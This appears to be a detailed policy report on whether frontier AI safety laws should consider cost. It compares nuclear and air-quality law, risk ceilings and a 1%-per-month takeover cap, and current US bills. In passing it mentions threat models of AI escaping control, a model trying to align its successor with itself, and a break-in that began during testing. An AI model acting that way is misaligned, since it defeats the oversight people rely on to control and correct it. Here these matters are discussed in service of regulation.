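The D.C. Circuit relied mainly on the wording of the Act, which mentions health and safety but not cost. It also approved a 1973 decision in which the NRC's predecessor reasoned that a nuclear plant "is no safer because it is needed", and it relied on a 1961 Supreme Court case in which unions had challenged a permit to build a reactor. The unions feared that officials would find it hard to refuse an operating license once the company had spent so much on construction. The Supreme Court answered that the company was building at its own risk and that officials could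 not take its investment into account. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer that had spent billions of dollars training a model could not cite that spending as a reason to release it.

The NRC issued a clearer rule in 1988, and the court upheld it, according to ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989). The version in force in July 2026 (eCFR, *§ 50.109 Backfitting*) requires the NRC to order any backfit needed for adequate protection. But a plant may ordinarily choose the cheapest way to reach the required level, and the NRC may consider cost if it has to prescribe the method.

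The NRC applied both steps after the 2011 Fukushima disaster. According to an NRC table of its orders, it required hardened vents, which relieve pressure inside a reactor's containment, as a matter of adequate protection. It then ordered vents that would also work during a severe accident, and justified those as a substantial improvement worth the cost. Its order for better instruments in spent fuel pools fit neither category, so the NRC called them a significant safety enhancement and made an administrative exemption. Which step a measure falls under is evidently a matter of judgment, and an agency under pressure can reclassify it.

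The second step can involve arithmetic. The NRC had required plants to prepare for a complete loss of alternating-current power, and its staff later roughly estimated the rule's costs and benefits (NRC 1997). Plants had spent slightly less than $5,000 to avoid each person-rem, a unit that adds up the radiation doses of everyone exposed. The staff valued the benefit at slightly more than that, so the rule's benefits about equaled its costs.

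A government can also change the second step without changing the minimum. In July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed to keep its fixed limits on radiation doses but replace the "as low as reasonably achievable" principle, which resembles the British ALARP rule.

### Air quality, and the case against ignoring cost

The Clean Air Act comes closest to excluding cost from consideration. EPA must set national limits for common air pollutants at the level "requisite to protect the public health", with an adequate margin of safety. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court held that EPA may not consider cost when it sets them. Industry groups argued that a very expensive limit could damage health, for example by closing factories and impoverishing their workers. Justice Antonin Scalia accepted this but wrote that Congress had known it and had provided for costs elsewhere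 in the Act.

The Court limited how strict air-quality standards could be by reading "requisite" to mean sufficient but not more than necessary. Justice Stephen Breyer added that EPA need not eliminate every risk, however slight. But for pollutants with no known safe level, EPA has to choose a limit above zero without mentioning cost, and critics suspect that cost influences the choice anyway.

States can openly consider cost when they decide how to meet the limits. They can control the cheapest sources first, and the areas with the worst ozone have up to 20 years to comply. Los Angeles still exceeds the federal ozone limits, but officials have not closed its roads to meet them. Legislators may also set aside a law that ignores cost when it would ban something popular. A 1958 statute barred any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, whatever its benefits. In 1977 officials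 moved to ban the sweetener saccharin after tests on rats, but Congress suspended the ban.

Scalia also wrote the leading opinion for the opposite view, in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015). The case concerned mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants, which EPA could regulate if it found this "appropriate and necessary". EPA made that finding without considering cost. It later estimated the cost at $9.6 billion a year and the benefits it could value from reducing the toxic pollutants themselves at $4 million to $6 million a year. The Court held, by five votes to four, that EPA had acted unreasonably. Scalia wrote that it was not "even rational" to impose billions of dollars in costs for a few dollars in benefits.

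The dissenting justices agreed that an agency should normally consider cost, but thought EPA could do so later, when it set the actual limits. Whether the rule seemed irrational also depended on which benefits one counted, because the same equipment would remove fine particles and other pollutants. With those included, EPA put the benefits at $37 billion to $90 billion a year.

The two cases are legally compatible, because Congress can tell an agency to ignore cost but has to do so clearly. An AI statute that told a regulator to require "appropriate" safeguards would probably let it consider cost, while one that required "adequate protection" might forbid it. As a general argument about rationality, *Michigan* is strong when an expensive measure removes a tiny risk, but much weaker against a minimum requirement that prevents a catastrophe, because preventing one is a very large benefit. An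 AI regulator often can't tell which of these situations it is in.

### Risk thresholds for frontier AI

The most direct way to set a minimum requirement without regard to cost is to state the highest acceptable probability of a given harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines this approach. A risk threshold of this kind is the same as a risk ceiling. For example, a model might not be allowed to raise the chance of a successful biological attack by more than a stated amount.

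Most developers instead use capability thresholds, which require extra safeguards once a model can do something dangerous, such as guide an amateur through making a pathogen. Laws often use compute thresholds, based on how much computing went into training. Computing is easier to measure than capabilities but is a poor guide to danger. Capabilities are a better guide, though the danger also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself.

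Koessler and colleagues give five arguments for risk thresholds:

- They concern the harm itself, so regulators are less likely to restrict harmless models or miss dangerous ones.
- Regulators can measure different dangers in the same units, and spend effort where it reduces the most risk.
- A developer that estimates a risk has to act on the result.
- A limit fixed in advance makes it harder for a developer to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.
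- Developers can choose their own safeguards, so the law does not commit them to methods that may soon be out of date.

They also give four arguments against risk thresholds. Estimates of AI risk are very unreliable. A general-purpose model has very many effects, and somebody has to decide which ones count. A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to produce a low estimate. Finally, any threshold implies a view on what a life is worth and how much caution uncertainty demands, and people disagree about both. Koessler and colleagues answer the last point well by pointing out that developers already make these judgments, without stating them, whenever they release a model.

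They conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them until risk estimates improve. A regulator could use risk thresholds mainly to help choose capability thresholds. Crossing a risk threshold could also trigger further tests or a report to the regulator, without automatically blocking the model.

Copying a risk limit from another industry would do little to settle the limit for AI, because limits differ enormously between industries. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the highest yearly probability that regulators accept ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. How strict a limit is also depends on which hazards it covers. American space regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three launch hazards, then replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, so the total allowed rose only from 90 to 100 in a million.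 Similarly, a 1% limit for cyberattacks alone would be much looser than a 1% limit covering every danger from a model.

Koessler and colleagues would let regulators consider cost in either of two ways. A regulator could set a higher ceiling on risk when safeguards are expensive, which the D.C. Circuit forbade the NRC to do. Or it could set a ceiling without regard to cost and apply a rule such as ALARP below it, as Britain does.

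### A cap of 1% a month

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by a group that forecasts AI development, proposes a ceiling on existential risk. The government would appoint several outside assessors and give them the same access as a company's employees. Each would estimate the chance that the company's work over a coming period leads to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would average the estimates and require each company to stay below a maximum, for example 1% a month.

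The group derived this figure from a chain of guesses. It supposed that AI developed at full speed would take 18 months to go from automating all software engineering to surpassing top human experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of takeover during that time. It thought a good system of risk assessment could lower the chance of takeover to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Dividing that 40% among three companies gives roughly 1% per company per month.

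The length of the period makes a large difference. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month, the total risk would be about 42% after 18 months and about 60% after 30. Staying under the cap would probably make development take longer.

The AI Futures Project itself calls the cap "enormously high". By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would bring down an aircraft. The cap is so high because the group based it on how far the United States could reduce the risk alone without losing its lead, not on how much risk the public should have to accept. The proposal is a risk ceiling in form, but an achievability test sets its level. By any ordinary meaning of "adequate protection", a 40% chance of losing control of the future would require developers to stop.

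The cap still has advantages over a fixed delay. A developer could move faster whenever it showed that its work was safe, and would have reason to use methods that are less efficient but easier to control. If assessors caught a model trying to align its successor with itself instead of with people, the developer could reduce its risk by withdrawing that model, whereas slowing down would leave it in place. The group also warns that companies would press the assessors for low figures, that a hostile government could use a subjective estimate to punish a company it disliked, and that a monthly limit gives little reward for research whose benefits come years later.

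### Why a ceiling and a deadline can conflict

Proposals like this one contain two promises, that the risk will stay below a ceiling and that the delay will be too short for a rival to take the lead. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows that a regulator can't guarantee both without knowing how productive safety research is.

In his model, a developer divides its computing power among customers, research that makes AI more capable, and research that makes it safer. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which protects against the dangers of later models too:

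Monthly hazard = (danger from using the current model + danger from advancing to a stronger one) × e^(−S)

A hazard is a rate, so it can exceed 1. The most capable model in Gan's main scenario has a hazard of 2.82 a month from use alone if nobody has done any safety research, which would leave only about a 6% chance of getting through a month without a catastrophe. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. Safety research therefore has to cut the hazard to a fifty-seventh of its original level. The least time this can take is:

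Minimum months = ln(2.82 ÷ 0.0492) ÷ (a × 0.236) = 17.2 ÷ a

Here 0.236 is how much knowledge the developer gains each month if it devotes all its computing to safety, and a is the productivity of safety research relative to the value Gan fitted to the AI Futures Project's guesses. Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows 12 more because the group estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers halted. If 17.2 ÷ a is more than 30 months, the developer cannot keep both promises under any plan.

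| Productivity of safety research (a) | Minimum months of safety research | Can a regulator promise both? | Loss to customers over five years, cheapest plan of this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.2 | Yes | 4.1% |
| 0.69 | 24.9 | Yes, barely | 13% |
| Between 0.57 and 0.69 | 25 to 30 | Unknown | – |
| 0.5 | 34.4 | No | – |

To show that success is possible at 0.69, Gan describes a developer that does nothing but safety research for a year and then follows its original development path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so development needs an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. Customers get nothing for 30 months. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, from 75% at full speed.

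If safety research turns out to be less productive than estimated, a developer cannot meet both the ceiling and the deadline. Slowing down just enough to respect the ceiling would mean a delay of 25 months at half the fitted productivity and 52 months at a quarter. A legislator who thinks cost should never weaken the minimum has to accept those delays, because insisting on the deadline would let the cost of falling behind set the level of safety.

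Gan says the numbers are illustrations, and they depend heavily on the starting guesses. If the full-speed risk were 10% instead of 75% and the ceiling stayed the same, the minimum would be about 6 months instead of 17. If half of what researchers learn from early models stopped applying to later ones, a year of safety research followed by the original path would succeed only if research were more productive than the fitted value. But the basic logic doesn't depend on the numbers, because a strict ceiling always requires some amount of knowledge and nobody can promise when researchers will have it.

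Gan also finds that a monthly ceiling limits the total risk only loosely. A developer that stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months would run a 77.2% chance of catastrophe, slightly more than the 75% with no ceiling. In his simulations the risk is much lower because the hazard reaches the ceiling only near the end. A limit on total risk over the whole period would avoid this problem.

### Nobody can measure the risk yet

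Gan assumes that a regulator can observe the hazard, and at present none can. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, notes in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that leading developers' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and truly independent audits. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, suggests estimating the hazard with forecasting systems that a public or outside agency would build on top of frontier models. Each system would read the code, training runs and research notes of every leading developer and estimate the chance of particular disasters over the next 1 to 12 months. The estimates would trigger regulation.

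Forecasts that draw on inside information would probably be better than guesses from outside. An agency could also test the forecasting systems on fairly common events, such as a model gaining an ability earlier than expected. Passing such tests would not show that the systems can predict a catastrophe, which is rare and may have different causes. Systems built on frontier models might share the faults of the models they are used to assess.

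The objection rules out a cap that automatically stops a developer at 1.1% and lets it continue at 0.9%, but not a minimum requirement that ignores cost. The NRC can turn "adequate protection" into a list of equipment and procedures without making plants prove an exact probability of disaster. An AI regulator could similarly require particular safeguards, whatever they cost, before a developer uses a model with certain dangerous abilities. It might choose the wrong safeguards, since it has far less experience than nuclear engineers, but it could act before anyone had a reliable estimate of the risk.

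### Stopping one developer may help another

A rule that stops a careful developer may only move the dangerous work to a less careful one. This risk also affects voluntary promises to stop, such as the one in Anthropic's safety policy. In 2023 the company promised to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, with no exception for cost. Under a new version that took effect in February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The Future of Life Institute has urged the company to reverse the change.

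Anthropic's condition can reasonably be defended on the grounds that if a rival with weaker safeguards would build the same model a month later, Anthropic would lose its position by pausing and do little for the public. But if two closely matched developers both applied the condition, neither would stop, however dangerous the models became. Koessler and colleagues describe a similar problem in measuring risk. If developers count only the danger they add to what their competitors will do anyway, each can behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

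The change also shows that a ceiling is weak when the company it binds can rewrite it. Anthropic may still choose to delay a model, as it has since done, but its old promise was meant to hold even when stopping was expensive.

The argument is weaker against a law, because a law can stop all the developers in a country at once, though not their foreign rivals. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at 4 to 8 months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up after an American halt because much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods. American developers are also poorly protected against theft by states, so racing ahead may give China the most dangerous models soon after they are built. On these estimates, a country could enforce a strict minimum alone for several months, perhaps a year. After that, it would need an agreement with its rivals,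 or would have to decide whether falling behind is more dangerous than the models it has stopped.

### Delay has victims too

A rule that ignores cost sounds most convincing when the cost is money. But delays caused by a requirement can also lead to deaths, and it would be odd for a safety rule to ignore them.

The air-quality case suggests a way to draw the distinction. Before the case reached the Supreme Court, the D.C. Circuit had told EPA to consider whether ground-level ozone also protects people by blocking ultraviolet light. EPA therefore had to ignore its limit's cost to industry but consider whether cleaner air would cause some skin cancers. An AI law could likewise tell a regulator to ignore a developer's expenses and lost sales but count both the lives a requirement would save and the lives lost to delay. This distinction would be hard to maintain because developers would describe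 their commercial losses as delayed cures, much as the industry groups in *Whitman* argued that expensive rules make people poorer and therefore sicker. The regulator would also have to estimate the deaths from delay, which brings back most of the difficulties of a cost-benefit test.

Delay can even increase the risk that a ceiling is meant to reduce. Gan considers a rule that limits the computing power that developers may use to make AI more capable and reserves a quarter for safety research. If that research achieved nothing, the rule would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because it would prolong the danger from models in use. Slowing down reduces the risk only if developers use the time to make their models safer. A minimum that requires working safeguards is therefore easier to justify than one that only requires developers to wait.

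## What American laws and bills ask of frontier developers

American lawmakers have rarely said which of these standards they are using. The first state bills on frontier AI required developers to take reasonable care or barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The laws that states later passed mostly require developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, whatever level of safety the plan is meant to achieve. The most detailed bill in the House of Representatives defines an acceptable level by comparing a model's benefits with its risk.

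### Reasonable care and unreasonable risk

SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It was meant to prevent "critical harms" such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place, and would have been barred from releasing a model while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

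Unlike the duty of care, which concerns what a developer does, the ban depends on the risk that remains afterwards. If a developer has tried every known method of stopping a model from deceiving its testers and none works well, it has probably taken reasonable care. But the remaining risk may still be unreasonable, in which case the model has to stay off the market. The ban therefore covers cases where no known method works well, which is where an achievability test requires least.

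It is unclear how much cost would have counted under either phrase. A court could have measured reasonable care with the Hand formula, which compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it avoids. The bill also listed factors for a court to consider, including the quality of the developer's safety plan and how it compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. Cost was not on the list, though nothing in the list excluded it.

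The comparison with other companies could have weakened the standard. If a safeguard costs $30 million and avoids $50 million of expected harm, a developer that leaves it out is negligent under the Hand formula. But if none of its rivals uses the safeguard either, the developer can argue that its plan is as good as theirs. Judge Hand rejected that defense in a 1932 case about tugboats that lacked working radios. He held the owner responsible even though few others in the trade supplied radios, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a new device.

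New York's legislature passed the original version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage.

"Unreasonable risk" has had two opposite meanings in American law. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let EPA restrict chemicals that posed such a risk, and the court that struck down the asbestos ban in 1991 read the phrase as requiring EPA to weigh costs against benefits. Congress amended the act in 2016, and EPA now decides whether a risk is unreasonable without considering cost, which it considers only when choosing restrictions. A court applying the original RAISE Act could have followed either meaning, and the choice would have made a large difference for a very profitable,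 somewhat dangerous model.

### What the states enacted

California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025 without a duty of care or a ban on unreasonable risk. A developer with revenue above $500 million a year must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

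New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to model it on California's law, a change that removed the ban on unreasonable risk. The amended act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 is similar but adds outside audits.

None of the three laws sets a level of safety that models must meet. A developer could probably comply with SB 53 by publishing and following a framework that tolerates a 5% yearly chance of catastrophe. It could later raise that limit to 10%, as long as it published its reasons within 30 days. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants stricter federal rules, published a blueprint called *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* in August 2026. The blueprint calls the state laws necessary first steps but notes that they don't guarantee adequate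 frameworks.

Cost is barely an issue under laws of this kind, because writing and publishing a document is cheap for a company with $500 million in revenue. The laws may still make models safer, because a company will hesitate to announce that it accepts a 5% chance of catastrophe, and outsiders can compare one company's limits with another's. Ordinary negligence law also still applies, so after a disaster a court could ask whether the developer had taken reasonable care and use the published framework as evidence. Negligence law helps less if the damage exceeds what the developer can pay.

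### An acceptable level of risk in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would go further for the largest companies. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the bill. It was introduced on July 23, 2026, as H.R. 9925 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), and grew out of a June draft called the Great American AI Act. The law firm DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft could override the three state laws on frontier developers.

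Developers would have different duties depending on their size:

| Group | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for a yearly audit of whether it does so |
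| Very large frontier developer | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safety measures are good enough |

The yearly audit checks only whether a developer has followed its own framework. The bill's independent verification organizations would judge whether a very large developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, that means enough mitigation for a model's "anticipated benefits" to "outweigh its catastrophic risk".

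The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) matches the summary and adds that the comparison must account for "the probability and magnitude" of both the benefits and the risks, which makes it close to an expected value calculation. A verifier could presumably still give extra weight to the worst outcomes, since "outweigh" does not have to mean simply multiplying probability by magnitude.

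The comparison seems to include every kind of benefit, but it includes only some kinds of harm. The harm must cross the usual threshold of 50 people or $1 billion in a single incident, and the model must cause it by helping somebody make or release a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. A thousand separate frauds of $2 million each would not count, even though they would cause $2 billion of damage in total.

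### Total benefit and the next safeguard

The definition compares a model's total benefit with its total remaining catastrophic risk. A marginal test would also evaluate each additional safeguard separately, and the two methods can produce very different results.

Suppose a model has anticipated benefits of $50 billion a year and a 1% yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. Its expected harm is $10 billion a year, so it passes easily. If its developer could cut the chance to 0.6% by spending $20 million on better monitoring, that would avoid $4 billion of expected harm, 200 times the cost. The definition doesn't require the monitoring because the model has already passed, but a marginal test would. These figures, like the others in this comparison, are invented.

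In effect, the definition creates a risk ceiling that rises as a model becomes more useful:

Highest permitted chance of catastrophe = anticipated benefits ÷ loss

For the model above, that is 5% a year. If its benefits were $500 billion, the permitted chance would be 50%. The most capable models are likely to be both the most useful and the most dangerous, so the permitted chance would be highest for the models that most require a strict limit.

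The ceiling also depends heavily on which catastrophe the verifier considers, and can be either extremely lax or stricter than anything else in American AI law. An attack that kills 50 people counts as a loss of about $710 million, so on a literal reading a model with $50 billion of benefits could cause 70 such attacks every year and still pass. But if the catastrophe is the one Shulman and Thornley valued at $1,300 trillion, the same model passes only if its chance of causing it is at most 1 in 26,000 a year. A 1% chance would be 260 times that limit.

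The definition does not mention the cost of safeguards. That cost could matter indirectly, if a safeguard made the model less useful or delayed it. Otherwise, a developer whose model fails the comparison can't use the expense of safeguards as an excuse. Leaving out the cost can also let a model pass when releasing it would make society worse off. Suppose a model brings $1 billion of benefits and $1.2 billion of expected catastrophic harm, and the only available safeguard costs $600 million and removes $300 million of that harm. With the safeguard, the model passes because its $1 billion of benefits exceeds the remaining $900 million of expected harm. But after paying for the safeguard, society is $500 million worse off than if nobody had released the model.

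Negligence law already contains a better version of the rule. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential 1965 summary of American law, treats a risk as unreasonable if it outweighs the usefulness of an activity or of the way somebody carries it out. Driving to work is useful enough to justify a small danger to pedestrians, but driving there with worn-out brakes is unreasonable because new brakes are cheap. The FRONTIER Act's definition weighs the risk only against the usefulness of the activity, not against the usefulness of the way it is carried out.

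The first comparison is still useful, because someone who looks only at the next safeguard might approve each step and never ask whether the finished model should exist. Congress could keep the total comparison and also require the developer to have adopted every safeguard whose expected benefit exceeds its cost.

Other parts of the bill might partly fill the gap. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for frameworks and could use them to mandate cheap, well-known safeguards. Those regulations would probably have to pass the White House's cost-benefit review, which considers alternatives. But the bill gives no standard for how demanding the requirements should be, and the sponsors' summary describes the Under Secretary's rulemaking power as "narrow".

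### Who would estimate the benefits

The bill doesn't explain how to estimate a model's benefits. A company that wants to become a verifier would send the Under Secretary a plan with its proposed metrics and methods, and the Under Secretary would license the company after finding every part of the plan adequate. The plan must describe the technical qualifications of the verifier's staff, who would presumably be experts in AI safety. Forecasting a new model's benefits to medicine or economic growth is a different skill, and people who have it disagree greatly.

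The verifier's reports must cover the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and mitigation, along with any weaknesses, but they need not estimate benefits. A verifier could therefore conclude that benefits outweigh risks without publishing a figure for either, and outsiders could not tell which assumption the conclusion depended on.

Much of the evidence about benefits would come from the developer, which has a strong incentive to be optimistic. The developer would also choose its verifier, and would probably prefer one that accepted forecasts of cured diseases to one that counted only the benefits it could document. The bill has some safeguards against this. Verifiers must show that they are independent of the AI industry, the Under Secretary can order a new assessment to check an earlier one, and a verifier can lose its license if models it approved turn out not to meet the standard.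 The Under Secretary must also set minimum requirements for assessments, and could use them to impose a common method for estimating benefits.

A common method would have to specify whether to count all of a model's benefits or only those it adds to what existing models provide. Suppose a new model would bring $50 billion of benefits a year, but its predecessor, which is still available and much less dangerous, already brings $48 billion. If the new model carries $10 billion of expected catastrophic harm, it passes if the verifier counts all its benefits but fails if the verifier counts only the added $2 billion. The bill refers to the anticipated benefits "of a frontier model", which better fits counting all the benefits, although counting only the added ones makes far more sense.

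Models that developers use only internally are even harder to assess. The verifiers would have to cover them too, because a model can escape or attack other systems before anyone releases it. If a model's main job is to help build its successor, most of its benefit depends on a system that does not exist yet. A generous estimate of the successor's value could justify almost any risk in the meantime.

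### What happens when a model fails

If a verifier finds that a model's risk is too high, it recommends corrections. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do, and the verifier then has a week to give its opinion on whether that is enough. The Under Secretary receives the results within 30 days of the original report.

This bill's standard is the most carefully defined in any of these bills, but as written it applies mainly to reports. The penalties, up to $1 million a day for each violation, apply to developers that fail to hire a verifier, refuse it access, or don't file and publish the required reports, but not to developers that only fail to reach the acceptable level. The Under Secretary's licensing rules must deal with "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might allow the Under Secretary to make corrections compulsory, but a developer would surely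 dispute that in court.

The Secretary of Commerce applies a different test and can suspend a model, for up to 45 days at first and then for 90 days at a time, if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary does not consider the model's benefits in making that finding, so a verifier could approve a model because it is so useful and the Secretary could suspend it the next day. This is a reasonable safeguard against the worst results of the total comparison.

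But the bill doesn't make clear how much danger the Secretary would need to find. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", so on a literal reading the risk has to exist now, but the disaster could be years away. A court might well read the definition more narrowly. A catastrophic risk must also be "foreseeable and material", but the bill gives no figure for either word, so one Secretary might suspend a model over a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster while another tolerated a 1 in 20 chance.

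The emergency power would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. ARI claims that the Trump administration already regularly blocks releases of frontier models based on unspecified criteria. If that is right, developers currently face an unpublished standard, and even a vague statutory test would be an improvement.

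### Anthropic's draft, ARI's blueprint and a kill switch

As Baker Botts describes it, the draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans and undergo regular reviews by registered outside evaluators. The firm's account includes no requirement to compare benefits and risks.

Its test for blocking a model is a foreseeable, near-term risk of catastrophe. This works like a risk ceiling that sets the size of the harm at the usual threshold but does not specify its probability, so "foreseeable" could include a very small chance. On paper, neither the expense of fixing a model nor its usefulness would excuse a risk above the ceiling. But a judge who is asked for an injunction ordinarily considers the hardship to each side and the public interest, so cost could still affect the decision unless the statute prevented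 it. If the risk were below the ceiling, the developer's own plan would largely determine how safe the model is.

Under ARI's blueprint, a federal regulator would write minimum standards for developers' frameworks and revise them on a fixed cycle, drawing on companies' commitments, its own technical analysis and independent research. The standards would follow the best practices that safety science supports, but the regulator would not have to accept the industry's customs. "Proven feasibility informs the floor but does not cap it", in ARI's words, so the regulator could require more than any company has shown to be possible. This is stricter than a best-performer rule, which requires companies only to match the leaders.

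The standards could also never be loosened, since a regulator could replace a technical requirement only with one that kept the public's margin of safety at least as large. This would stop developers from weakening their promises when competition gets harder, as they can under SB 53. But overly strict requirements would be hard to undo. If a regulator required a six-month test and later learned that six weeks caught nearly all the same problems, it would have to prove that the shorter test was just as safe, even if the longer one delayed valuable models. ARI limits the damage by ending the whole system after nine years unless Congress renews it.

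ARI doesn't say how expensive a standard may be. Its blueprint covers only developers that spend at least $100 million a year on training, which makes affordability less of a worry, but companies of that size can still go bankrupt. The blueprint is also strict about uncertainty. When people dispute whether a safeguard is adequate, the developer should stop until the dispute is settled, whereas a cost-benefit analyst would first estimate how much stopping would cost.

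The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would require a specific ability rather than a general level of safety. Companies would have to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill is a response to the break-in at Hugging Face, but it might not have applied to that incident, because the break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill covers systems that companies offer to others and incidents outside structured testing.

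The four proposals differ a good deal in who can halt a model and why:

| Proposal | Who can halt a model | What they must find |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce, with court review afterwards | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable, near-term risk above the harm threshold, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control |
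| ARI's blueprint | Senior federal officials for 72 hours, then a court | Substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials | A reported incident that the bill covers |

OpenAI wants Congress to require testing, outside assessments and incident reports. The government would learn much more about a model's danger from these measures, but they would not settle how much danger is too much. The same is true of the voluntary accord that the heads of six technology companies signed with President Trump in September. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the accord relies largely on measures such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors.

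### The Senate talks and the new Congress

Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar are discussing a "duty of care", language also used in SB 1047. Developers would have to prove that they are taking reasonable steps, but Reuters could not find out what would count as reasonable. The Secretary of Commerce could also send government auditors to test products. Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's top Democrat, has given input on the text.

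The most important detail is whether the standard weighs costs against benefits or follows what careful competitors already do. A cost-benefit reading could require expensive security for a very dangerous model even if no rival has it. Under the other standard, the leading developers would hardly have to change anything. Congress could choose between the two in a single sentence of the statute.

*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce a bill within a week. By September 29 the negotiations had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), and Cruz said that his committee could take up a bill only after the election. In late November he hoped the parties would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator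 proposes select committee on AI*.

Democrats will control that Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They are 31 House seats and 11 Senate seats short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. Trump said in September that the government already has adequate powers over technology companies, so either he will have to change his mind or many Republicans will have to vote for a law. As of early December, AP found no consensus on which ideas would make it into final legislation.

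Members of Congress are still proposing new measures. On November 19, two House Democrats and a House Republican published an outline for AI safety legislation (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Representative Lieu, who sponsored the kill switch bill and will join the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting another bill on testing, audits and disclosure. Senator Sanders still wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, which would apply regardless of cost.

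Representative Lori Trahan, the leading Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, is rewriting it and may go ahead without Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build new models. None of the reported changes concerns the comparison of benefits with risk. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January lapses, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs, which gives them a chance to fix the definition.

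The change in the treatment of state law may matter most for the level of safety. The July text would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. A plain ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk arguably falls outside these areas, so New York could perhaps restore its original rule, but it could not require outside audits to enforce it. In its response, ARI objected to the July bill's treatment of state safeguards and its lack of a channel for whistleblowers to report violations. Trahan's new outline would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. A state could then add the missing marginal test by requiring cheap and effective safeguards even for models whose benefits exceed their risks.

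## What safety measures cost, and what each test would then require

A legislature that wants developers to adopt every cheap and effective safeguard has to know what each one costs, and developers publish little about that. Anthropic's share prospectus, public since October 2026, contains unusually detailed accounts for a frontier developer. But the company treats its computing power as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it decides what goes to training, research and customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). An outsider can't learn from accounts like these what it costs to test a model for dangerous abilities or to guard its weights.

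### Costs from other fields, and one from AI

Compliance costs in other industries are better documented. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) collects several estimates. California put the initial cost of complying with its consumer privacy law at about $55 billion. Companies in the United States and Canada spend about $61 billion a year on complying with rules against financial crime. The average American firm spends 1.34% of its labor costs on tasks that regulation requires.

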